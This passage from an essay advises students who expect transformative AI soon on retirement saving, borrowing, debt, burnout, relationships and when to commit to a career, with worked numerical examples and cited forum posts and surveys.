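*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes multiplying what you would normally save by your estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you plan to retire. Someone who would otherwise save $6,000 a year and puts that chance at 30% would save $1,800. The post says the right amount is probably somewhat higher, and makes exceptions for people whose employers add to their contributions and for people who may soon lose their jobs to AI. The second exception could cover many students, so the rule is a poor guide for them, because they may need the money long before they retire.

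Saving money that turns out not to be needed is a smaller mistake than failing to save money that is. Suppose a graduate saves $5,000 a year for ten years and earns 5% a year after inflation. She ends up with about $63,000, enough to live on for two years at $30,000 a year. If AI then makes everyone rich or kills everyone, she has missed $5,000 of spending a year while she had a salary. But if she spends the money and AI takes her job, she could have nothing to live on. On 18 November, Annapurna (2026) asked an online forum, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* The post had two replies, and neither person was in favour of stopping. One argued that even someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, because in that case they have their whole life ahead of them.

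The same beliefs can seem to justify borrowing. A commenter on *AI 2027* offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but thought that people who believe in them should first take bank loans while the terms are good enough. If someone borrows $10,000 at 8% and repays it all after five years, she owes about $14,700. On average she gains if there is less than a 68% chance that money will still matter to her then. But this counts every dollar equally. If she has lost her job by then, a dollar she repays could easily matter twice as much to her as a dollar she borrowed, and the threshold falls to 34%. Few people can be more than 66% sure that money will stop mattering to them within five years, and most banks want monthly payments from the start.

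Debt also makes a plan harder to change. Someone who owes $600 a month may have to turn down a low-paid fellowship that suits her. In a survey of 5,000 American adults that Cameron describes in *Why Gen Z's wealth-building future could be threatened by AI*, 29% of Gen Z said debt had affected their plans for long-term goals such as owning a home, a higher share than in any other generation. Credit card debt is riskier than an English student loan, because card payments are still due if the borrower loses her job, while student loan repayments fall with her income. It usually makes sense to pay off high-interest debt before investing, while keeping a little cash for emergencies.

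In a survey by TIAA, a company that sells retirement products, 51% of Gen Z said AI threatened their ability to save for retirement, 11 points above the national average (Fore, *Despite being decades away from retirement, Gen Z is the most worried*, 2026). A worried saver can use a Roth IRA, an American retirement account for income she has already paid tax on, and take out her own contributions at any time instead of waiting until she is 60. A commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension* points out that American means tests generally don't count retirement accounts, so someone who loses her job may be able to claim benefits without emptying her account first.

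One computer science student who replied to the post on retirement saving planned to buy shares in AI companies as protection against losing work to AI. This makes some sense for a translator, since the shares might rise as her income falls. It protects an AI engineer less well, because she could lose both her job and her savings if the AI boom ends. The student expected thousandfold returns, which are not a sound basis for a budget, and the post's author recommended some diversification.

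### Distress, burnout and relationships

Planning around a short future can make people ill. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone describes seeking counselling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years within a few months. They compared it to a terminal diagnosis, but with added uncertainty and the isolation of having few people to share it with. Antidepressants helped. The person still saves for retirement, but also spends more freely on quality of life, throws more parties for the people they love, and is moving into AI work. These changes would be easy to live with if transformative AI came late, so they are a better response than giving up saving or friends.

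Burnout seems common among people who work on AI safety, other threats to humanity's survival, animal welfare and similar causes. In a survey of around 80 of them, 59% reported burnout, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey was small and had no comparison with other professions. Short AI timelines may not be the main cause, since many newcomers to AI safety move between programmes of three to five months and have to keep applying for the next one. Someone who finds this hard might do better with a permanent job in a related field, even if it seems less urgent.

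*What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* mentions people who have put parts of normal life on hold because they consider AI an emergency. That can work in a short emergency, but nobody knows when this one will end. Suppose someone works 25% more than she can sustain, burns out after 18 months and can't work for a year. A colleague who works steadily overtakes her after about 22 months, and she returns more than seven months of work behind. In this example, overworking gets more done only if AI arrives in less than two years.

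Impatience can also lead people to choose worse projects. In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, an organiser with the campaign group PauseAI US complains that people drawn to the group often get frustrated with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather post something that goes viral, although this rarely achieves much. Some of them think a strategy lasting three to six years means the organiser isn't taking the danger seriously. The organiser, who has an interest in defending the slower strategy, replies that it brings benefits along the way. Whether a plan does this is a good test of any plan that takes several years.

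Sleep, exercise and treatment for depression improve nearly every plan on nearly every timeline. Friendships do too, but they take years to build. According to the career essay that proposed the warning signs, people can build financial resilience in months but can't hurry relationships. Friends also help when a plan fails. If plan Z is to stay with a friend, that may no longer be possible after two years of neglecting everybody.

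### When to stop keeping options open

80,000 Hours is critical of the advice to keep your options open. It says people who follow this advice usually take a generically prestigious job, such as consulting, and hope to work out later what they want to do. They then stay too long and gain only average career capital, when they could have advanced faster towards something better. It recommends that people who are unsure either test their options actively or commit to building the best transferable skills they can, perhaps at a startup.

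The first calculation supports this view. A flexible plan that teaches the student nothing was best for only a narrow range of forecasts, and even then it was only slightly better than the alternatives. She may learn a great deal about business from two years of consulting, but she won't learn whether she would enjoy laboratory research. If she needs to know that, three months in a laboratory would be more useful.

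People also become good at things by continuing to do them. Suppose a person produces one unit of useful work in her first year in a field, two in her second, and so on. Six years in one field produce 21 units, while two years in each of three fields produce nine. If she tries one field for a year and then spends five years in another, she produces 16. The trial was worth making if it led her to a field where her work is at least a third more valuable, but she can't keep repeating it. Broad skills reduce these losses because some of what she learns in one field helps her in the next, but she still loses some output each time she starts again.

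Commitment also affects how other people treat a student. A supervisor has less reason to spend a year training someone who might leave soon, and may give the difficult project to a colleague who has promised to stay. A student who tries to keep every option open can therefore lose the best ones, because they are offered to someone else.

80,000 Hours suggests exploring until you have a reasonable guess about where to aim, without waiting to feel confident. In its guide, exploration is most common between 18 and 24, building career capital between 24 and 34, and using it after that. Someone who is 20 and expects transformative AI around 2032 would be 26 when it arrived, so she can't follow that timetable. 80,000 Hours says people with very short horizons can start using their career capital sooner. She might explore for six months, then commit for two years, which is long enough to finish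 something, and reconsider earlier only if one of the signs on her list appears.
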